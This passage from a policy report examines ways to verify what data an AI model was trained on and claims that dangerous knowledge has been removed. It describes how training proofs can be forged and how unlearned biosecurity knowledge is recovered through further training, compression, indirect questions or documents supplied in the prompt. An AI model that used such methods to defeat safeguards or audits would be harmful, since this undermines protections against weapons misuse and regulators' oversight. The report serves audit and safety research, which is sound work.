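The automated check covers far more of the corpus. It samples a tenth of the billion documents, or 100 million, which would include about a hundred of the thousand rare items. But the software has to recognise them, and a keyword filter that easily finds a banned slogan may miss a recipe for a toxin written in ordinary laboratory language. Because the pass mark is a percentage, the sample could contain two million flagged documents and still pass.

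Such a test offers little to an individual, as the earlier cases show. If the corpus contains one copy of the cycling newsletter with the address of the woman in Lyon, the automated check has a 10% chance of including it, and the manual check has a 1 in 250,000 chance. The corpus contains three copies of the Nantes article, so the automated check has a 27% chance of including at least one. An inspector who has the corpus can instead search all of it for the woman's address or the newspaper's article.

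Searching and sampling both depend on the provider handing over the corpus it used for training, and not a copy with the newsletter removed.

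## Technical proofs of what a model was trained on

If a developer could prove which data a model's weights came from, an inspector would know that he had the real corpus. He could then settle most claims that particular data was not used by searching the corpus. He could also check the summaries that California and the EU require against it.

### Replaying a training run

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way for the owner of a stolen model to show that they trained it. During training, the owner records the batches, the settings and, at regular intervals, the weights, along with a cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, of the data. A verifier later loads one set of saved weights, trains on the recorded batches up to the next saved point and compares the resulting weights with the owner's. That stretch of training passes if the difference is below an agreed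 tolerance.

The verifier repeats training in short stretches because rounding differences between runs build up. Jia and colleagues retrained a small image classifier using the same starting weights and batch order. After all 78,000 steps, the distance between the new and original weights was about 95% of the distance between two separately trained networks. When they reproduced one step at a time, that figure was about 0.1%.

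To save work, the verifier replays only the stretches of training with the largest weight changes, assuming that a faker has to make big jumps. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that a faker can use this rule to control which stretches the verifier replays, and can produce a false proof with less computation than training requires. They concluded that a provably robust check would require solving open problems in the theory of deep learning.

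Making a false proof cost as much as training would deter a model thief, but a developer that wants to hide a library of pirated books might be willing to pay for a second training run.

### Committing to the data in advance

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a scheme for dealing with this stronger opponent. The developer gives an auditor a training transcript with the corpus, the code and the saved weights, and the auditor runs several tests on it.

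The scheme first takes away the developer's freedom to choose the order of the data. Before training, the developer hashes every document, joins the hashes together with a random number r, and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ r).

Here H is the hash function and ∘ means joining end to end. The number s determines the model's starting weights and the order of the documents. If the developer later replaces the newsletter with another document, s changes, and the new order doesn't match the saved weights. This blocks the forgeries that Thudi and colleagues described, because a forger can no longer pick a convenient substitute for each batch.

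The auditor next checks that the saved weights fit the order. Language models briefly overfit to whatever they have just been trained on, which Choi and colleagues measure as

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out documents) − (loss on document d),

where loss is a measure of how badly a model with weights W predicts a text. M jumps at the first saved point after the model trains on d, then gradually fades. The auditor takes a sample of the documents that belong to one segment of the run, and counts how many jumped by more than the median for the whole corpus. If the order is false, each document has an even chance of doing so. With 100 documents, 65 or more would beat the median by luck only about 0.2% of the time.

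A similar test checks for documents that the developer claims to have used but actually left out. The auditor finds the jump size that 10% of held-out documents fall below. About 10% of the claimed documents in a segment should also fall below it if the developer used none of them, and very few should if it used them all. If 5% do, the developer left out at most about half of the segment.

Documents that the developer secretly added are harder to detect because the auditor doesn't know which texts to test. The auditor can look for unusually large changes between consecutive saved sets of weights, then rerun those segments of training along with some random ones.

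Choi and colleagues tried the tests on GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens of web text. In public models from the Pythia family with up to a billion weights, they found that the overfitting became clearer as the models got larger. In one simulated fraud, the developer joined the first half of one training run to the second half of another. The weights jumped at the join, and the later weights showed no trace of the earlier documents. When the developer smoothed over the jump with invented weights, those weights failed the overfitting test. The tests also distinguished an honestly reported segment from one with 5% of its documents missing. Adding 5% of computer code to a segment of web text caused a visible spike in the weights, which a replay confirmed. Apart from the replays, the tests used 1.3% as much computing power as the training.

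A developer could still add a modest amount of data to a few segments without being detected. Choi and colleagues therefore say their method can't yet detect copyright violations, and it would almost certainly miss three copies of an article about a factory fire. The developer might also disguise larger additions by using a smaller step size than it reported. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, a common last stage in training chatbots, because much of the data doesn't exist until the model generates it. The auditor also needs access to the corpus, the weights and the code, as well as hardware that can repeat parts of the run.

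### The odds of a spot check

Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments, 10 of them false, and the auditor replays 100 chosen at random, allowing repeats. Each choice has a 99% chance of missing the false segments, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

If he never picks the same segment twice, his chance rises slightly, to 65%. It falls quickly when fewer segments are false:

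| False segments out of 1,000 | Chance of catching one with 100 replays | Replays for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 10 | 63% | 299 |
| 3 | 26% | 998 |
| 1 | 10% | 2,995 |

If the developer trained on the three copies of the Nantes article in three different segments and left them out of the transcript, the auditor would have about a one in four chance of replaying one of those segments. To be reasonably sure of catching the omission, he might as well replay the whole run.

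These odds also assume that replaying a false segment always exposes it. If the auditor has to tolerate rounding noise, a single article may change the weights too little to notice.

### Replays that match exactly

The auditor needs no tolerance if the developer eliminates the noise, which comes from chips adding numbers in different orders. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), from the company Gensyn, describes a language model trained with software that fixes the order of every sum. Anyone can replay a training step on an ordinary graphics chip or an Apple computer, and the result should match the original to the last bit. If the original step had included an undeclared document, the results would not match.

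Gensyn published the whole corpus, a hash for every step and the weights after every hundredth step, so that many volunteers can each check a few steps by replaying them and together cover the whole run. The model has 1.61 billion weights, and training it this way cost about five times as much as with ordinary optimised software. Partly for that reason, it was trained on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model. The replays also depend on Gensyn's proprietary software.

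Exact replay is less burdensome when a company only fine-tunes an existing model. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) uses LoRA, a common shortcut that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. The company hashes and seals its records before the auditor randomly picks which steps to replay. The replays matched exactly on models with up to 14 billion weights. With 7 billion weights, the precautions slowed training by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the texts.

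In one trial, the researchers falsified three of a run's 100 steps. A random audit reached one of the three on its eighth pick, after replaying 34 steps in 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. They also tried checking steps with odd-looking records more often. This cut the audit time by 49% and 67% in two scenarios where the company had secretly raised the step size, but added 38% in one where it had skipped some updates. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of cheating to expect therefore can't rely on this method to save time.

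ReplayAudit needs the same type of chip and the same software as the original run. The prototype checks the hash of each batch, but this does not prove that the batch came from the agreed dataset, which is what a publisher would most want to know.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

Someone has to see the data to replay a training run. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this because it shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer first makes a commitment to its corpus, a fingerprint that fixes the contents without disclosing them. It then expresses each training step as equations that connect the committed documents and the old weights to the new weights. The auditor poses random challenges about these equations, and a developer whose equations don't hold has almost no chance of answering correctly. Few challenges are needed. For example, one standard technique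 checks a sum of a billion terms in about thirty short rounds.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, a system that would be well suited to supporting a claim that a work was not used in training. The developer commits to its corpus and weights and proves that training on that corpus produced those weights. Auditors can later query the hidden corpus and weights and get answers with proofs that they are correct. The newspaper in Nantes could in principle learn whether the corpus contains its article without the developer having to show the corpus to anyone.

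The obstacle is the time it takes to make the proof. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 system called Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of an image network. That network had only 10 million weights, according to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reached language models with 13 billion weights by proving only the training of an adapter. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a survey by the ReplayAudit team, says that method takes two to four minutes per step, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, the hardware that trained a model in a month would need about 83 years to prove the training.

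Proofs for adapters also leave out the base model's corpus, where the newspaper's article is much more likely to be. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), for example, describes a proof that a model came from a public base model through training only on batches from a committed dataset.

zkLLMPoT is far cheaper, at 131 seconds for the main operations of a model with 13 billion weights, because despite its name it doesn't prove anything about training. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. The newspaper could use this to get honest scores for its article, but it would then face the usual problem with membership inference, that nobody knows how often a high score is a false alarm.

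An auditor who accepts a zero-knowledge proof relies on well-studied mathematics, but also assumes that the equations cover everything that matters, which they may not. When Xia and colleagues left one link out of a checker they had built for ReplayAudit, a cheater could swap the base model undetected.

### Signed records from secure hardware

Some chips can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that the rest of the computer can't tamper with. The chip hashes the program and signs the hash with a secret key stored in the hardware, so an outsider can check which program is running. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a version for training, in which the keys are used to sign a record of the starting software and of all data and code loaded later. An auditor can use the signatures to confirm that the logs are genuine,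 but still has to obtain the complete logs and read them.

Secure hardware can run a finished model with little slowdown. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a slowdown of 1% to 3% on Nvidia's B200 chips with careful configuration, and of 30% to 40% with standard software. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reported that output on a single H100, an older chip, fell by 18% for a model with 7 billion weights and by 21% for one with 30 billion.

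Training is much harder to run in secure hardware. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, consider it impractical to train a large model entirely this way, because the work is spread over many chips and not all types of chip offer the protection. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) takes much the same view. In Jin and colleagues' method, the developer trains on normal chips and saves intermediate results. A secure processor then reruns randomly chosen blocks of the training, each covering a few layers of the network over a few steps, and compares the results with the saved ones. The customer learns whether each block passed without seeing the weights. But the comparison allows for rounding error, so it could well miss a single document added to the training data.

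The auditor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the developer may have the chips in its own building. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that the chips' physical security was not designed to withstand an untrusted operator, and that a signed result from one chip may not give an auditor enough information about a run on many chips. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for keeping signed records throughout a model's life, leaves coordination between training machines to future work.

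| Method | Largest model | Added cost | What the auditor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript tests (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion weights | 1.3% of training, plus replays | That the developer made no small additions |
| Exact replay of a full run (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.61 billion | About 5 times normal training | Gensyn's software, and that someone replays every step |
| Exact replay of fine-tuning (Xia and colleagues) | 14 billion, adapter only | 13–50% slower training at 7 billion weights, plus the audit | The steps nobody replays, and the base model |
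| Zero-knowledge proof (Liao and colleagues) | 13 billion, adapter only | About 1,000 times the training step | The cryptography, the equations and the base model |
| Secure hardware (H100 benchmark) | 30 billion, running a finished model | 18–21% less output | The chip maker and the chips' physical security |

### Where the data came from

Even a perfect proof that a certain corpus produced certain weights doesn't show that the developer obtained the corpus lawfully. Anthropic, for example, downloaded pirated books and also scanned printed ones. Once software has cleaned up the text, the pirated and scanned copies of a novel may be identical and so have the same hash.

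One remedy is *ZKPROV* (2025), which lets a developer prove that a designated authority has authenticated its dataset, without revealing the contents. GEMA, for instance, could sign a file of the lyrics it had licensed. That would work for licensed collections, but nobody can authenticate billions of scraped web pages in this way. For those, the auditor would need a dated record of each site's robots.txt file, and would have to trust whoever kept it.

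Data can also reach a model through an earlier model. Jia and colleagues address part of this problem by requiring a separate proof for any model whose weights the developer used as a starting point. Uncertainty accumulates along the chain of proofs. If an honest proof passes 95% of the time, four will all pass only about 81% of the time.

Their rule covers inherited weights but not distillation. If a developer trained a model only on stories written by another model that had learned from pirated novels, the developer's proof would be genuine, and a search of the corpus would find no pirated novels. To close this gap, the developer would need a proof for every model that had written any of the corpus. It might manage that for its own models, but a scraped corpus also contains text from other companies' chatbots, usually unlabeled.

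### Whether the proven model is the one in service

A developer could prove the training history of one model and serve its customers a different one. It might do so without meaning to deceive anyone, because companies often adjust a model after release, and each adjustment produces new weights that the old proof doesn't cover.

This is probably the easiest gap to close. The developer can run the model in secure hardware that signs a hash of the weights, with the modest overhead measured on the B200 and H100. Jin and colleagues' system also lets customers check that an answer came from the verified model. Zero-knowledge proofs lag behind secure hardware but are getting faster. An earlier system needed over 13 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists a vendor, Attestable, that reports proving 53 tokens per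 second for a model with 31 billion weights. A regulator would still have to require such checks on the service the public uses, not just on a copy set aside for inspection.

### Models that already exist

None of these methods can fully cover a model trained without keeping the necessary records. Choi and colleagues' scheme requires the developer to hash the corpus before training starts, exact replay needs special arithmetic throughout the run, and a chip can't sign for data it processed years ago. A developer that kept its batches and intermediate weights could offer them for an approximate replay, but an auditor would have to consider whether the developer had edited them since.

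For most of the older models whose training summaries are due under the AI Act by August 2027, the only way to get a full proof would be to train a replacement from scratch and keep records this time. The proof would apply to the replacement, not the original model.

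## Claims that dangerous knowledge has been removed

If a developer could prove exactly which documents it used for training, that would settle whether the Nantes newspaper's article was among them. Finding out whether the model can help someone make a toxic molecule would still require testing the model itself.

### What the law asks for

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law on advanced models requires developers to remove dangerous knowledge. Removal matters legally when a developer relies on it to show that a model is safe enough.

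Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to mitigate that risk. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice, describes one way to do this. It assumes that these duties will apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Under the chapter, a company may release a model only after determining that its risks are acceptable. The company's safety measures must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which includes jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and further training by an attacker.

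The chapter gives eight examples of safety measures. The first is filtering training data, but the example it gives is data that teach a model undesirable behavior, not dangerous facts. Unlearning isn't listed, but the list is open-ended, and Marino and colleagues include unlearning among the ways a developer might comply with Article 55.

A developer that relies on either method has to defend it in a report to the AI Office. The developer must explain why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margin is and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that explanation. It must also describe the limitations of each safety measure and include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test.

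*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, bars companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries by giving expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon. A company that falsely claimed to have removed the relevant knowledge from its model would probably break this rule.

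The rule doesn't apply to statements a developer made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments added this exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, and only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

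### Filtering and unlearning

A developer can filter the corpus before training to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, using software to find and remove documents about subjects such as enhancing viruses. The developer can also use unlearning to take the knowledge out of a finished model. Filtering can't help with an existing model, and a developer that finds a gap in its filter has to train again. Unlearning costs much less and can be repeated.

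Unlearning is usually judged against a model retrained without the forget set, but this standard doesn't fit the removal of dangerous knowledge well. The forget set in an erasure request is specific data, such as a particular newsletter, whereas a body of dangerous knowledge may, as Marino and colleagues note, have no direct connection to identifiable training documents. Even a model retrained on a filtered corpus may have the dangerous ability.

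*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a compromise in which the developer confines the dangerous knowledge to a small subset of the weights during training and deletes those weights before release. The developer could still offer the complete model to trusted users such as virologists.

### The WMDP benchmark

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced what became a standard test for dangerous knowledge. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which experts wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so the experts asked about neighbouring subjects and about precursors and components of dangerous knowledge. They also removed 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive. A model scored about the same on those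 questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public test is a reasonable substitute for more sensitive questions.

Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method called RMU. As a model reads a text, each layer of the network represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which the later layers use. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations for dangerous texts while leaving those for ordinary texts alone. It does this by minimising

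L = average over dangerous tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α · average over ordinary tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖².

Here h(t) is the changed model's activations for token t at a chosen layer, and h₀(t) is the original model's. The vector u points in a fixed random direction, and c sets how far the method pushes the activations in that direction. A larger α protects ordinary knowledge more strongly.

Random guessing would score 25% on WMDP. RMU brought three models fairly close to that and had little effect on a broad test of general knowledge:

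| Model | Biology, before and after | Cybersecurity, before and after | General knowledge, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

General knowledge changed little overall, but accuracy fell sharply on introductory virology and computer security, which nurses and network administrators need. Li and colleagues did not try to remove the chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the harm to the model's other abilities.

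The researchers tried to recover the removed knowledge. Simple classifiers using the model's activations did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for a jailbreak succeeded on the original Yi model in under 50 steps but failed on the altered one after 2,500, though they tested only one question from each subject. They also warned that RMU, which changes only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They left further training by attackers out of their threat model, reasoning that a company that keeps its weights private can always apply unlearning just before deploying the model.

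### How the knowledge came back

Later research showed that the warning was justified. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) summarises findings that people could often recover unlearned knowledge by training the model a little further, and that much of the information may remain in the weights.

The extra training need not be about the dangerous subject. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Doshi and Stickland in which ordinary training on unrelated data restored the knowledge. A company that adapted such a model to answer customers' questions could therefore undo the safeguard without noticing. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) suggests that this happens because unlearning often leaves the weights close to their old values. In its experiments, later training on unrelated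 material moved the weights back towards those values.

Other routine changes can have the same effect. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that existing unlearning methods fail when the model is compressed to four bits per weight, a common way to run a model on cheaper hardware. It addresses this finding to readers including policymakers who rely on unlearning for safety certification.

Test results also depend on how testers phrase their questions. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compared direct questions with ones that require several steps of reasoning. For five unlearning methods, including RMU, the indirect questions recovered more of the supposedly removed facts from most of the models. The methods seem to block direct recall of a fact but leave related facts from which the model can reconstruct it. An inspector who asks only direct questions will therefore overestimate how much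 knowledge has been removed.

These results make a low WMDP score poor evidence that the knowledge is gone from the weights. Unlearning may still be useful when people can only type prompts to a company's chatbot, because they can't retrain or compress the model behind it.

### The "Deep Ignorance" experiment

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that never learned the material would resist recovery better. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens.

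The filter used key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. It flagged every document in the corpus that contained at least two of the terms. The stricter version removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main corpus and 9.36% of those in a smaller one used at the end of training. The more lenient version passed flagged documents from the smaller corpus to a classifier, which cleared nearly half of them. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

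WMDP was a flawed measure of the result because a model could score 46% on its biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore kept only the 868 questions that three other models couldn't guess from the answers alone. They also made a harder test of 1,076 questions, in which the model rates each answer separately so it can't compare them.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test. They scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice test, though an unlearning method called circuit breaking produced even lower scores. The researchers found no loss of knowledge outside biology.

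The filtered models did best when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge. Earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred steps of further training, but the filtered models still substantially resisted after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Training on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly defeated circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

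O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many. The training took about 17 hours on two chips, and an attacker who had got that far could easily continue. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power, since WMDP cost over $200,000 and a truly dangerous collection would require rarer expertise. But they don't know how good the data would have to be.

The filter could not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood both further training and text supplied in the prompt.

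A filtered chatbot with web search might therefore gain much of the knowledge that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the chatbot probably adds little in such cases, since a person could use the search engine directly. This is reassuring for papers that anyone can follow, but less so for papers that a novice could find but would need an expert to explain, because the chatbot might be able to explain them.

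### Weaker and stronger results

Anthropic got a smaller effect from filtering. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained a model from scratch on the rest. Its WMDP accuracy was 30.8%, compared with 33.7% for a model trained on unfiltered data. They call this a 33% reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. If both models guessed at random on every question they couldn't answer, the unfiltered one could answer about 12% of the questions without guessing and the filtered one about 8%.

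The experiment also showed that a filter is hard to judge without training a model. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents made the results slightly worse when the researchers added it to the filter. They suspect real web pages differ too much from the test documents. They left open whether further training would restore the knowledge.

Two experiments used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, which did less harm to other knowledge. For their largest models, filtering slowed the learning of medicine as much as cutting computing power 7,000-fold would have, and the effect grew with model size.

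*DETER* (2026) is less encouraging. Its largest filtered model, with about a billion weights, needed only 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a short novel, to match an unfiltered model at predicting such text. Also training the model to be bad at medicine raised this to 2.09 million tokens, which is still very little.

The contrast with the 300 million tokens in the "Deep Ignorance" experiment probably has a lot to do with what each team measured. A model can get better at predicting medical prose by learning its vocabulary and style, but it needs particular facts to answer questions about viruses. The subjects and filters also differed. A regulator would need to know which measure a developer used before accepting that the developer's filtered model resists tampering.

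These models are all much smaller and less capable than leading commercial ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that larger models may need more thorough filtering because they learn more from each document. If so, a few hundred missed documents might affect a commercial model more than they affected the models in these experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as effective against some unwanted abilities, but lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to training data quality among the difficulties.

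Developers disclose little about how they filter training data. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's documentation for its 2025 open-weight model mentions filtering out harmful content, in particular hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, who worked on the "Deep Ignorance" experiment, told the magazine that large companies could certainly filter their data, "and who knows if they do it". O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers had mentioned such filtering, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

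### What a run of failures can show

Suppose an inspector asks a model for help with a toxic molecule in n independent ways, and every attempt fails. As with repeated attempts at extraction, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ if each attempt succeeds with probability p. The highest p that the inspector can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Since ln(0.05) is about −3, this p is roughly 3/n when n is large. After 300 failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%. That may sound low, but an attacker can keep trying:

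| Failed tests | Highest success rate still plausible | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 1,000 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

The tests also have to be independent. If the inspector's 3,000 prompts are slight rewordings of 30 ideas, the bound may be closer to 10% than to 0.1%.

More importantly, the bound applies only to the kind of attempt the inspector made. Someone who had sent an RMU-treated model 300,000 direct questions could have reported a very low figure, but a regulator could not have used it to predict what the model would do after compression or further training. A model trained on filtered data might fail every question until someone pasted a relevant paper into the prompt. Attackers have a reason to look for methods the inspector didn't try. O'Brien and colleagues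 accept that their tests give only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave.

Multiple-choice scores have a similar weakness, even without an attacker. A model that guessed every answer on the 868-question test would usually score between about 22% and 28%, and one that knew 4% of the answers and guessed the rest would average 28%. A model that scores near chance could therefore still know about 30 answers, possibly the ones that matter.

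### Knowledge that nobody put in

A model that has never seen instructions for making a dangerous molecule might still produce them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes evidence that language models can infer general knowledge from facts scattered across their training data. It leaves open whether dangerous abilities could emerge in practice from filtered data.

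A model may well be able to work out chemical knowledge that was removed, because textbooks teach general methods that work for harmless and harmful substances alike. A developer could filter out every mention of a toxin and still have a model that understands the reactions involved in making it. Filtering out the reactions too would make the model useless to a pharmacist. Models that reason better also depend less on having read any particular document.

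This makes dangerous knowledge harder to rule out than a person's address or a newspaper article. A model can't work out where a particular woman in Lyon lives by reasoning about street names, so a complete and honest search of the corpus would show that it never learned her address from its training data. A similar search for the toxin would show only that the model had not read about it. SB 53 refers to "expert-level assistance", which a model can give whether it remembers the answer or works it out.

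### Is evidence of low risk enough?

Developers can reasonably reply that the Code requires acceptable risk, not proof that dangerous knowledge is absent. A model could retain some of that knowledge and still be of little use to a terrorist. Li and colleagues point out that even a model with a high WMDP score may be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps needed to build a weapon. SB 53 excludes risks from information already publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. On this view, a regulator should ask how much the model adds to what a malicious person could do without it.

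This is a good reply for a model that stays on the developer's servers. As well as removing knowledge, the developer can screen prompts and answers, suspend suspicious users, and withdraw the model if a new attack succeeds. Unless someone steals the model, attackers can't freely alter its weights, so the most damaging findings about unlearning matter less.

The reply is much weaker for a model that anyone can download. The developer can't monitor its users or recall the copies, and attackers can both train the model further and supply it with documents, a combination that defeated every safeguard in the "Deep Ignorance" experiment. The evidence also goes out of date. The Code requires a developer to update its report when better testing methods undermine its case, but the update doesn't change the copies people already have. A company that released an RMU-treated model in 2024 could have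 shown the best test results then available and still been wrong about what the model retained.

Even for a model on the developer's servers, someone has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. One in a thousand might be tolerable if the chatbot swears when it fails, but not if it helps to cause an epidemic. Estimating the probability of an attack from a WMDP score also requires estimates of how many people would try, how skilled they are and what else would stop them, none of which WMDP measures. The AI Office would be judging the developer's argument as much as its measurements, and the developer chooses much of the evidence.

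SB 53's good-faith exception raises a similar problem after a claim has been made. If researchers recovered dangerous knowledge from a model whose developer claimed to have removed it, California's attorney general could probably show that the claim was false. The developer could answer that it had run the standard tests and believed the results. That answer would have been fairly convincing in the spring of 2024, but it is less so now that so many published studies have recovered unlearned knowledge. The developer's internal test results could also defeat it if they contradicted the claim.

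A developer could avoid much of this difficulty by claiming only that a model scored no better than chance on a named test after a stated amount of further training on stated data. An outside auditor with the weights could check that claim by repeating the work, whereas no existing test can confirm that the knowledge has been removed. The auditor could also run the developer's filter on the corpus and see what it missed, but this would have to happen in private. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, released their models and code but not the documents they removed.

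## Precedents from company accounts, minerals, vehicle emissions and nuclear material

A developer that promises only a stated score on a named test is giving the kind of assurance that company directors, importers and car makers have long given regulators. In those fields too, the people who make a statement know far more than the people who rely on it. Over decades, regulators there have learned which statements to trust, usually after a scandal.

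### Company accounts

Enron, an American energy trader, collapsed in late 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. In June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had audited both companies. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002.

Section 302 of the Act makes a company's chief executive and chief financial officer personally accountable for its quarterly and annual reports. With each report, both sign a certificate stating that, as far as they know, it contains no material falsehood. According to FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, they also certify that they have told the outside auditor and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the company's financial controls, and about any fraud, however small, by employees with a significant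 role in those controls.

Section 906 requires a second certificate for every report that contains financial statements. The two officers may sign this one together, as Perkins Coie's *Practical Guidance on Section 302 and Section 906 Certifications* (2003) explains. Under the U.S. Code's *18 USC 1350* (2002), an officer who signs it knowing that the report breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. If the officer does so wilfully, the maximum rises to $5 million and twenty years.

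These certificates, like the sworn statements in the FTC's deletion orders, are only as reliable as the signer's knowledge. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act. Several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to faking the company's profits, but he said they had hidden the fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. The head of an AI company could much more plausibly claim not to know what was in a corpus of several trillion tokens.

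Section 404 makes it harder for managers to claim they didn't know about problems in the accounts. They must report every year on the company's internal controls, and the outside auditor must attest to the report, as FindLaw explains. Congress later exempted smaller companies from the attestation requirement. Internal controls are routines that help prevent errors and fraud, such as a rule that whoever approves a payment can't also enter it in the books. The auditor can test them by picking some payments and following the paperwork. Auditors can also get evidence the company doesn't control by asking its bank for account balances and its customers what they owe. To get an invented sale past these checks, a company needs a customer who will lie for it or a convincing forgery.

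The Act also created a regulator for the auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its inspectors select some of each firm's audits and check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 46% of the selected audits in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) gives a higher figure for auditors of brokerage firms, 66% in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before.

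The combined rate for the four largest firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025 (Flook, 2026, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*). The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%.

The cause of the fall is unclear. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that it happened by chance at 1 in 14,000. The cause could be better auditing, a different method of inspection or a more lenient regulator, and the article criticises the PCAOB for being "strangely silent" about which. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* notes that the results came from a mostly new board and a changed inspection programme. The percentages alone therefore don't show whether the audits improved.

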